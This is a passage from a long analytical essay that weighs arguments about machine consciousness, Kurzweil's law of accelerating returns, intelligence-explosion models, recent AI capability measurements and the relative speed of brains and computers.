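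Next, he argues that brains may do things that aren't computations in Alan Turing's sense. Turing's theory covers machines that follow rules for changing symbols one step at a time. The order of the steps matters, but their duration doesn't. In a brain, exact timing, electromagnetic fields and chemicals that diffuse through the tissue may all matter. A digital computer can approximate such processes, but if consciousness depends on the processes themselves, an approximation may not be enough. Piccinini also thinks consciousness may involve more than computation, so someone can accept his reply to Chirimuuta and still doubt that a digital copy of a brain would be conscious.

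*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) summarises Seth's positive case. The brain constantly predicts the state of the body and its surroundings, and uses these predictions to keep the body alive. Seth sees this activity as continuous with metabolism, the chemical processes by which each living cell maintains itself. An ordinary computer can run a program that makes predictions, but the program doesn't keep the computer's parts in existence. Seth doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, which he thinks becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He also allows that life need not be carbon-based.

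*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) identifies a weak form of Seth's view, in which consciousness depends on regulating the body, a function that only living systems can carry out. A stronger constraint would make the physical mechanism itself essential. For example, when a cell runs low on energy, the electric field across its membrane changes, which alters proteins throughout the cell at once. If consciousness requires sensing of that kind, a computer that only monitored its battery wouldn't be conscious, however well it responded.

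*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen to give another account of what makes living systems special. It holds that only a living system makes and repairs its own predictive model from within its own metabolism. Present computers don't, since people build and maintain them. But the robots Moravec imagined would maintain and rebuild themselves, so defenders of this account would have to explain why that isn't enough.

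Several published replies to Seth raise the difficulty of identifying which features of living systems consciousness depends on. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, supports research on the view but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on which substrates could be conscious. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological approach but thinks Seth is probably wrong to base so much of it on prediction. In the earlier *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he noted that biology textbooks describe what living things typically do without settling which of these activities make something alive. Biologists can manage without an answer,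 but a biological naturalist needs one, because a machine might share some of these activities and lack others.

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a problem for versions of the view on which the material matters even when the functions are the same. If two systems learned, talked, cooperated and planned equally well but only one was conscious, consciousness would make no difference to any of the abilities we normally associate with it. A biological naturalist can accept this, but it seems odd that consciousness would contribute so little.

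The most obvious evidence for Seth's view is that everything we confidently consider conscious is alive. But all these creatures also have nervous systems that process information in complex ways, so the observation fits functionalism equally well. Seth gives good reasons to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, but weaker reasons to believe that life is necessary.

### Fast machines without faster people

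If Chirimuuta is right, machines might still think much faster than people, but nobody could build a faster copy of a human mind. Sutton's argument for succession would be unaffected. Chalmers would lose brain emulation, his main reason for expecting machine intelligence, though machine learning might still produce such intelligence. His preferred future for humans would be much harder to achieve, because people who wanted to match the machines by giving up their biological core would have nothing to move into. They could attach computers to their brains, as Kurzweil expects, but any work that still had to pass through the brain would limit their speed.

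Chirimuuta thinks the only feasible path to a human-like machine is synthetic biology, which would mean building with living cells. A mind made that way might well be conscious, but if it relied on the same chemistry as a brain, it would probably be about as slow. Speed is also a problem on Seth's view. If an experience depends on how long certain processes take, running them a million times faster might change or end the experience.

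Copying a particular person might be harder than building a human-like mind. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any general method for making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) asked whether this prevents anyone from scanning and copying a brain accurately enough to predict what it will do. He considers the question open, because known physics and biology allow either answer. The answer depends partly on whether tiny quantum differences ever grow large enough to affect a person's behaviour.

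People who tried to upload would also find a practical obstacle easier to detect than one of principle. If copying a brain costs too much, the copies will work badly or nobody will be able to afford them. But if a copy can work perfectly and still lack consciousness because it isn't alive, it will report that the upload succeeded, and it will have no conscious mind to notice the failure.

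## Whether technological progress accelerates and will continue to

The first step of Kurzweil's argument is about how good technology will get and how soon, whereas Chirimuuta and Seth ask what machines could do even with the best technology. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the law of accelerating returns "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". Falling computer prices can't establish a claim that broad, so he also needs evidence from the rest of history.

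### Charts of major events

*The Singularity Is Near* offers evidence of acceleration in charts of major events, such as the formation of the Milky Way, the first flowering plants, rock art and the transistor. Each point on a chart shows how long ago an event happened and how much time passed before the next one. The intervals shrink steadily towards the present, from billions of years to a few decades.

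The data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who thought Kurzweil had misused them. Modis (2006) explained in *The Singularity Myth* that he had gathered fourteen lists of milestones but had failed to make them all independent. He had received one list without dates and added the dates himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" gave dates for the whole history of the universe. Most of the other lists came from specialists who covered their own periods, so some periods counted for more than others. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen of the others, and described all fifteen as independent.

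The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one event, and better lists would not remove it. In a blog post, *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2011) called the milestones arbitrary and doubted that technological change can be measured on a single scale. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) had already raised a similar worry in *Postscript Re*, where he asked whether such trends predict anything or whether people are just seeing a pattern in points they chose themselves.

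People also remember recent events better than old ones, which can create the pattern without any acceleration. Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate, but that an event from 1,000 years ago is only a tenth as likely to get onto a list as one from 100 years ago. If every tenfold increase in age has the same effect, the list will contain as many events from between 100 and 1,000 years ago as from between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. The intervals between listed events will then get shorter towards the present, as they do on Kurzweil's charts. Someone who made a list in the same way in the year 1500 would find the intervals getting shorter towards 1500.

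Modis came to suspect that fading memory might be enough to explain the exponential pattern in his own data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he recalled being told that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet, and wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

Memory probably doesn't explain all of the apparent acceleration. Early humans made much the same stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, and archaeologists would have found traces of anything as large as a railway. Technology has surely changed faster in the past few centuries than it did in the Stone Age, but we can't tell from the charts how much faster, or whether the pace is still rising.

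A physical measurement would avoid the problem of choosing events. Eden describes the physicist Eric Chaisson's proposal to use energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second per unit of mass. Chaisson finds that it rises from galaxies to living things to machines. He accepts that change accelerates and that superintelligence may come, but sees no reason to think superintelligence would matter more than earlier steps. His measure is objective, but it's an odd measure of technological progress because a machine that did the same work with less energy would score lower than the one it replaced.

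In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that his charts show only that there was acceleration in the past. The writer Kevin Kelly had cited an extension of one chart into the future, which Kurzweil called "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis is logarithmic. For a forecast, he said, one has to plot the trend against ordinary calendar time and check that technologies exist to sustain it.

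Modis used the milestones to forecast future change, assuming that all milestones are equally important and that a milestone brings more change the sooner the next one follows. On an exponential fit, each interval is slightly less than half as long as the one before. Such intervals add up to a finite time, as in the speed explosion, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. This fit predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year after that. An S-curve fitted the past about equally well but predicted the next milestone in 2033.

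Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, about twenty years after his first forecast, that none of the milestones due by 2018 had appeared. A defender of the exponential trend could name gene editing or deep learning as milestones, so the result again depends heavily on who makes the list. But nobody could plausibly name an event as important as the invention of agriculture for every week of 2022, as the exponential trend would require.

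### S-curves and new paradigms

Modis has a more general objection. He thinks that all natural growth follows an S-curve, and that people mistake the early part of the curve for an exponential. The usual S-curve is the logistic:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a × (t − t0)))

M is the ceiling, t0 is the time when growth reaches half of M, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. The growth rate depends on how much growth has happened and how much remains.

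The ceiling hardly affects a logistic curve early on. When the logistic has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 1 percent higher. The gap is 15 percent at 13 percent of the ceiling, and the exponential is not twice as high until the halfway point. Kurzweil's computing chart covers so many powers of ten that even a twofold gap would be hard to see, so a good exponential fit can't show that the ceiling is far away.

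It can't show that the ceiling is close, either. Modis argued that growth starts to affect society seriously only after it has reached about a tenth of its ceiling, so the trends Kurzweil cites must be near their limits. One example was the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore expected only three more generations of chips, so Modis estimated in 2012 that less than an eightfold increase remained. The latest Intel processor on his graph, Poulson, has about 3.1 billion transistors, which puts the ceiling at about 25 billion. But *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) gives a figure of 114 billion for the best circuits of 2022. That count is for two chips joined together, but each still has more than twice as many transistors as Modis's ceiling allows. Modis also wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but more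 than nine in ten Americans now use the internet.

Kurzweil answers that new methods of computing replace old ones, as they did four times in the twentieth century. In his reply to Lanier, he added that the approaching limit of the current method gives people a reason to look for a replacement, and that dozens of projects were already working on three-dimensional circuits.

Modis replies that a series of small S-curves can form one large S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil agrees that there is a final limit but thinks it is centuries away. They therefore disagree about how high the large curve goes, and past data can't settle that. Settling it would require knowing which technologies could come next and how far each could go. Kurzweil told Kelly that any forecast needs this check.

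Kurzweil's reply to Lanier also narrows the law considerably. He wrote that "it is specifically the processing and movement of information" that grows exponentially, and he granted that transport is at the top of an S-curve, because people feel less need to travel when they can communicate instead. This doesn't explain why airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, since people still take long flights and would like them to be shorter, though it may be true of business meetings. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that he chose technologies that fit his law and left out the many that don't. Even within computing, processor clock speeds stalled while calculations kept getting cheaper. A law that holds for some information technologies is still important, but it doesn't describe evolution or technology in general.

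### A population model that reaches infinity in 2026

World population shows how badly an extrapolation can fail after fitting a long record. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, calculated that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains, they took 24 estimates of world population between the years 0 and 1958 and fitted them to the equation

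dN/dt = a × N^(1 + k)

where N is the population, dN/dt is the rate at which it grows, and a and k are constants. With k = 0, growth would be exponential. The best fit gave k a value of about 1, which means that the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles. This is hyperbolic growth. The published solution was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

so the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The table compares this formula with United Nations estimates.

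| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Early October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 |

For over thirty years, the real population was slightly ahead of the formula. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But growth had already slowed well below the rate the formula required, though the total did not yet show it. That year the population had to grow by about 2.5 percent to stay on the curve, but it grew by only about 1.8 percent.

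Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?*, a page on a Lithuanian science site, attributes the equation's failure to its lack of a limit on resources. Modis argues more convincingly that people with rising living standards found other things they would rather do than have more children. Population growth slowed long before the Earth ran out of room. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't really believe the population would become infinite.

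This case shows that two thousand years of data and three decades of successful prediction are not enough to support a forecast of this kind. The forecast also needs some reason to believe that whatever drives the growth will keep working. The case doesn't show that computing will slow down, since growth in computing doesn't depend directly on how many children people choose to have.

### When research speeds itself up

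For technology, the driving force is supposed to be that existing knowledge helps people to make further discoveries. A simple model of this is

dW/dt = c × W^p

where W is technological knowledge, c is a constant, and p says how strongly existing knowledge affects the rate of new discoveries. Von Foerster's equation has the same form, with p close to 2. The percentage growth rate of W is c × W^(p − 1), so everything depends on whether p is below, equal to or above 1:

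- If p is below 1, knowledge keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls.
- If p equals 1, growth is exponential.
- If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and W becomes infinite at a definite date.

Suppose that W starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 10 percent a year at first. The doubling times are then as follows:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5.9 years |
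| Second doubling | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 4.1 years |
| Third doubling | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Infinite after | never | never | 20 years |

In all three cases, knowledge helps produce more knowledge. Kurzweil is therefore right that each stage of technology supplies tools for the next, but this alone isn't enough for even exponential growth. His law holds only if p is at least 1 or the supply of something besides knowledge, such as money or researchers, is growing.

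The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing the growth of transistor counts with the amount of research behind it. As Thorstad reports, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because, by 2014, the industry was putting about eighteen times as much research into each doubling. Because rising effort made up for falling productivity, someone who looked only at transistor counts would see steady exponential growth and might wrongly conclude that p equals 1.

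Forty-three years of Moore's law is about 21 doublings, and an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is slightly more than four halvings. Productivity therefore halved about once for every five doublings of the transistor count. With a constant amount of research, this means p is roughly 0.8, so progress would have slowed gradually.

Other fields have done worse. Thorstad cites a finding that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, rich countries spent over 60 percent more on research in 1991 than in 1971, while crop yield growth fell by 15 percent. These cases don't fit Kurzweil's model, even though his law always included rising investment. In his model, extra money makes growth speed up, but in these cases it was needed to keep growth from slowing down, or growth slowed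 anyway.

The result could be very different if machines replaced all human researchers and did research in proportion to W. This would add 1 to p, because W would then increase the research effort as well as affecting what each unit of effort achieves. A p of 0.8 would become 1.8, and growth would be hyperbolic until it reached some limit. The fall in productivity that Bloom and his colleagues measured is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion. Whether one follows depends on how completely machines can replace researchers, and on whether the rest of AI research behaves like chip design.

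### Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion

Thorstad thinks an explosion is very unlikely. He rejects the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim about growth, which he calls extraordinary and says needs extraordinary evidence. That demand is reasonable for the model in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen. It should be weaker for Chalmers, who allows centuries. His example of a hundredfold gain in 98 years needs growth of about 5 percent a year, which is a lot to sustain for a century but isn't unheard of.

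Bostrom's model defines recalcitrance as the design effort needed to raise a system's intelligence by one unit. He argued from Moore's law that recalcitrance falls as systems improve. Thorstad objects that Bostrom wrongly treated the effort behind Moore's law as constant, and concludes from the eighteen-fold rise in the effort needed for each doubling that recalcitrance has risen. The objection is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. The effort needed for each added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. By that measure, Bostrom's assumption was only slightly too optimistic.

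Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware does. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022), which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil.

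This is strong evidence that computing power isn't the same as intelligence, but whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's. A machine that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo points, but its odds against a fixed opponent improve tenfold each decade. Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a plausible measure on which machine performance has grown exponentially, and says nobody has. METR's measurements of AI systems, discussed below, are a serious candidate.

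The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a tenth of the work in research stays at its old pace, research as a whole can become only ten times faster. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and that nobody can speed them all up by a factor of thousands overnight. A defender can reply that a tenfold increase in the speed of research would still be enormous, and that researchers would look for ways around the slowest steps. Both points are fair, but they support a large acceleration more than an explosion within days or months.

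Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and each new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But a limit on transistors doesn't limit intelligence, because engineers can change the design of chips and programs. The human brain also runs on less than 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on very little power, although Chirimuuta would add that it may be possible only in living tissue.

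He also answers Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person, meant to show that small gains in intelligence bring large gains in design ability. Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is weak evidence about later research. Many people were probably also more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Together these points make Chalmers's example very weak evidence, though neither shows that he is wrong about how intelligence grows.

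### Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2023

Kurzweil's 2001 forecast that 1,000 dollars would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second around 2023 is precise enough to check, once we decide what counts as a calculation. Computers calculate much faster when they store each number with fewer bits. Scientific programs often need 32 or 64 bits per number, while many AI programs work well with 8 or even 4. Kurzweil was counting the simple operations of neural networks, so it is fairer to test his forecast at the lower bit counts.

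Graphics cards are among the cheapest ways to do such calculations. The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds and launch prices for its top consumer cards of October 2022 and January 2025. It excludes the cost of the rest of the computer and any gain from a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed when many of the numbers are zero.

| Precision | RTX 4090 ($1,599), calculations per second per $1,000 | RTX 5090 ($1,999), calculations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's forecast as a multiple of the newer card |
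|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 5.2 × 10^13 | about 380 |
| 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 4.2 × 10^14 | about 48 |
| 4-bit | 8.3 × 10^14 | 8.4 × 10^14 | about 24 |

The forecast was too high by a factor of 24 to 380. Kurzweil's chart used constant dollars, and American prices rose by about 70 percent between 2001 and 2023, so correcting for inflation reduces the smallest error to a factor of about 14. His own 2024 figure implies a factor of 40, which is within the uncorrected range.

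A factor of 24 is a modest error for a forecast made 22 years ahead, because Kurzweil was predicting growth of more than a millionfold. If price-performance doubles every sixteen months, as he now says, the error amounts to a delay of about six years. More importantly, hardware has improved without the acceleration his law predicted. In 2001 he expected the doubling time to shrink from one year to eleven months and then further, but sixteen months is longer than either. By 2026 his curve had reached about 10^17, more than a hundred times what the 2025 card offers even at 4 bits. At launch prices, the two cards offer almost exactly the same number of calculations per dollar, although two consumer products are too few to show that the trend has stopped.

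### AI capabilities up to late 2026

AI has improved faster than hardware prices have fallen. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's best models scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

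On this index, progress sped up once and has been steady since. Kurzweil's law implies that the rate should keep rising. However, the index's units have no natural meaning, so linear growth in the index could correspond to exponential growth in something people care about more.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic cited about 12 hours for its model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew roughly 200-fold in three years, or one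 doubling every four and a half months.

The time horizon has grown exponentially, as Thorstad asked, and the growth seems to have sped up. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, though later estimates by other groups are closer to four months. A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of the test tasks of that length, and real jobs are often less clearly defined than test tasks, so the horizon doesn't show that the model can replace someone for 12 hours of ordinary work.

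METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. We therefore can't tell from these measurements whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed down since the spring of 2026.

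### How far AI speeds up AI research

These trends would support Kurzweil's theory more directly if AI were causing its own progress. Some of the inputs to that progress have changed. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic is describing its own product, and it used its own models to make the ratings.

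Even at face value, the second figure implies only a limited gain in speed. If the 26 percent took no time and people did the remaining 74 percent at their old pace, the whole would be finished 1/0.74 times as fast, a gain of about 35 percent. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the part they lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time and experiments have to wait for computers.

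*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) independently found a similar gap between doing the work and getting useful results. AI agents received research questions from two unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't show what AI will do in general, but they suggest that choosing good experiments and judging their results may limit progress even when AI can do the programming.

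Rising spending is at least as good an explanation of the recent trends. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about 725 billion dollars for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. Yet Epoch's index has been rising at about the same rate as before. This resembles the history of Moore's law, in which the industry paid more and more to keep progress steady. Research on scaling, which Thorstad also discusses, supports this explanation. It finds that each further reduction in a language model's errors requires multiplying inputs such as computing power and data, rather than adding a fixed amount.

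The evidence supports a fast trend in one field, and heavy spending has paid for much of it. It doesn't support a law that covers drugs, aircraft and crops as well as chips. It also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because p could rise above 1 once machines can do nearly all of the research, which they can't yet do. If AI were already driving its own progress strongly enough, progress would keep its pace even if companies stopped increasing their spending, which they haven't done so far.

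## Whether faster computing means faster or better thinking

Kurzweil's charts show how much computing a dollar buys, but much of his case against the brain is that it is slow. Cheaper computing isn't necessarily faster, just as halving taxi fares lets a company send twice as many people across town for the same money but doesn't get any of them there sooner. An argument from this trend to better minds has to show that cheaper computing makes machines think faster or improves their thinking in some other way.

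### Cheaper computing and serial speed

Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps that must be done one after another. A clock times a processor's steps, so the clock rate is a rough guide to the processor's serial speed. The table gives the top clock rates Intel advertised for four of its processors.

| Year | Processor | Clock rate (million ticks per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 8080 | 2 |
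| 1993 | Pentium | 66 |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3,800 |
| 2024 | Core i9-14900KS | 6,200 |

Clock rates rose 1,900-fold in the thirty years to 2004, but only by about 60 percent in the next twenty. Heat was the main obstacle. A transistor uses energy each time it switches, so a faster clock makes a chip hotter. Engineers had compensated by lowering the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors. By the mid-2000s they couldn't lower it much further, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Engineers put several processors on each chip instead.

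Graphics cards are the clearest example of computers gaining speed mainly by adding processors. By Nvidia's specifications, its best consumer card of 2006 had 128 small processors running at 1.35 billion cycles a second, and the RTX 5090 of 2025 has 21,760 running at about 2.4 billion. The newer card does about 300 times as many calculations a second, with 170 times as many processors, each less than twice as fast.

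Serial speed is still improving because modern processors get more done per tick. They complete a chain of steps several times faster than those of 2004, but this gain is small compared with the fall in the price of computing. Electronic components have been much faster than neurons for decades, and their lead has grown little since 2004. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) describes a common argument that silicon is much faster than the brain and that its advantage doubles about every two years. The doubling in Moore's law, however, is in the number of transistors, and chip designers have used most of the extra ones to do more things at once.

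Doing more at once helps only with work that can be divided. A thousand processors can examine a thousand chess positions at the same time, but they can't finish a thousand-step calculation any sooner than one processor could if each step needs the result of the one before.

### Neurons and circuits

Neurons are slow compared with computers. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that the average neuron in the mammalian cortex fires only a few spikes a second. Moravec put the maximum at about 1,000. The fastest nerve fibres carry spikes at about 100 metres a second, and the thinnest, which lack the fatty insulation called myelin, at about one. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) gives a speed of around 100 million metres a second for signals in computers.

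| | Brain | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes or clock ticks per second | a few on average, up to about 1,000 | about 5 billion |
| Signal speed | about 1 to 100 metres per second | about 100 million metres per second |
| Time to travel 10 centimetres | 1 to 100 milliseconds | 1 nanosecond (a billionth of a second) |

Electronics are between a million and more than a billion times faster, depending on which figures one divides, and Kurzweil's ratio of ten million lies within that range. But these ratios can't be used to compare minds, because a brain and a chip get very different amounts done in each step. A single processor that updated one of the brain's 100 trillion connections per tick, at five billion ticks a second, would need more than five hours to update them all once, whereas the connections in a brain all work at the same time.

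Language models give a better idea of how fast machines now think, or at least produce sentences. A model that writes 100 words a second, which is fairly typical, is about 40 times faster than a person speaking at 160 words a minute. If its chips run at 2.4 billion ticks a second, each word takes 24 million ticks. This is because each new word depends on the ones before it and requires billions of calculations, and the chips also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. So although the machine's components are millions of times faster than the brain's, it produces words about 40 times faster than a person speaks.

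Distance reduces the advantage further in large machines. At five billion ticks a second, a signal travels only two centimetres between ticks. It takes a millionth of a second, or 5,000 ticks, to cross a data centre 100 metres wide. A signal in a fast nerve fibre takes about 1,500 times as long to cross a 15-centimetre brain. The machine's advantage is still large, but it is far less than a factor of a million.

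The figure of ten million applies best to a hypothetical machine with a separate circuit for every neuron and connection, all working at once and packed closely together. Such a machine might run a brain's processes millions of times faster than the brain does, but it can be built only if circuits can replace neurons. Simulations of large brain areas on ordinary computers often run slower than real brains.

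### The estimate of ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister instead studied human speed by looking at what people do. They estimated how many bits' worth of choices a person makes each second while performing a task well. In information theory, one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Slight differences in how hard someone strikes a key don't count toward this rate, because they don't change the text.

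Finger speed might be the limit, so Zheng and Meister also looked at contests in which people take in information before acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. The table shows how to calculate the rates from this figure.

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
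|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising a list of zeros and ones | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone, one of the eye's receptors for colour and detail, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. They put the ratio of sensory input to behaviour at around 100 million and think it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. *The restless brain* gives older estimates with a similar ratio, in which ten billion bits a second reach the retina and at most about 100 reach awareness.

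Ten bits a second is best read as an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister themselves list reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and object recognition at 30 to 50. The estimate also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. These figures differ from ten by a factor of five at most, which hardly matters beside a ratio of 100 million.

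A more serious criticism is that the measure leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second if 14 groups of joints each have ten possible positions and are recorded ten times a second. That is an overestimate for such a coarse description, because it treats each joint's position as independent of the other joints and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Real movements are smooth and coordinated, which makes them much more predictable. Sauerbrei's point still stands, though he finds the case for a low rate in conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

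The biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, suggests how both can be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. For each turn, the fingers must also grip, push and correct themselves with fine timing, but practised movements and reflexes take care of that. The 10 bits include the decisions but not the work of carrying them out.

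The measure also leaves out how hard the decisions are. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits. A grandmaster who thinks hard for ten minutes before moving therefore produces less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A machine that produced a million times as many bits per second would not necessarily think a million times faster, because it could be making easy choices. The estimate shows that people act on the world slowly, but not how much thought goes into each action. Meister admitted in an interview with The Transmitter that no useful theory explains why the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain involved in decisions, needs a billion neurons to handle so few bits.

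The low rate is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's merger. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. Zheng and Meister predict that even through an implant, his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well. Jiang is more cautious, because every existing measurement comes from people using their natural bodies, and the brain might form plans internally at a faster rate that nobody has measured. But he points out that a device that reads more of the brain's activity will pick up words a person considered and rejected as well as those she meant to say, so she would still have to confirm which to send. If he is right, better implants would help people with damaged nerves or muscles a great deal, but would speed up healthy people much less.

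### How far biology could speed up

Kurzweil thinks that fast thought requires nonbiological parts, but engineers might instead improve biological ones. The obvious option is a bigger brain. Jiang reports that the volume of mammalian brains has grown several thousandfold during evolution, while the frequencies of their main rhythms have stayed much the same. Signals have further to travel in a large brain, so some of its long fibres have to be thicker to carry spikes faster.

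In nerve fibres insulated with myelin, signal speed is roughly proportional to diameter, so faster fibres take up more room. If a brain doubles in width, its long fibres have to be twice as long. To carry signals across in the same time, they also need twice the diameter, which gives them four times the cross-section. Each fibre then takes up eight times the space. The brain also has eight times the volume, so it has no room for additional long fibres. Large brains avoid this limit because only a small proportion of their long fibres are thick, and the rest are slow.

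Packing neurons more densely would shorten the distances between them, but it would require thinner fibres, which carry signals more slowly and less reliably. Spikes depend on channels in the cell's membrane that open and close partly at random. In a very thin fibre, a few channels opening by chance can set off a false spike.

Making neurons fire more often would use more energy. If half of the brain's 17 watts goes on signalling, a brain whose neurons all fired ten times as often would need about 94 watts, more than a whole person uses at rest, and the blood would have to carry away the extra heat. Running the brain warmer would speed up its chemistry, since many biological reactions go two or three times faster at a temperature ten degrees higher, but a rise of about five degrees is enough to damage a human brain.

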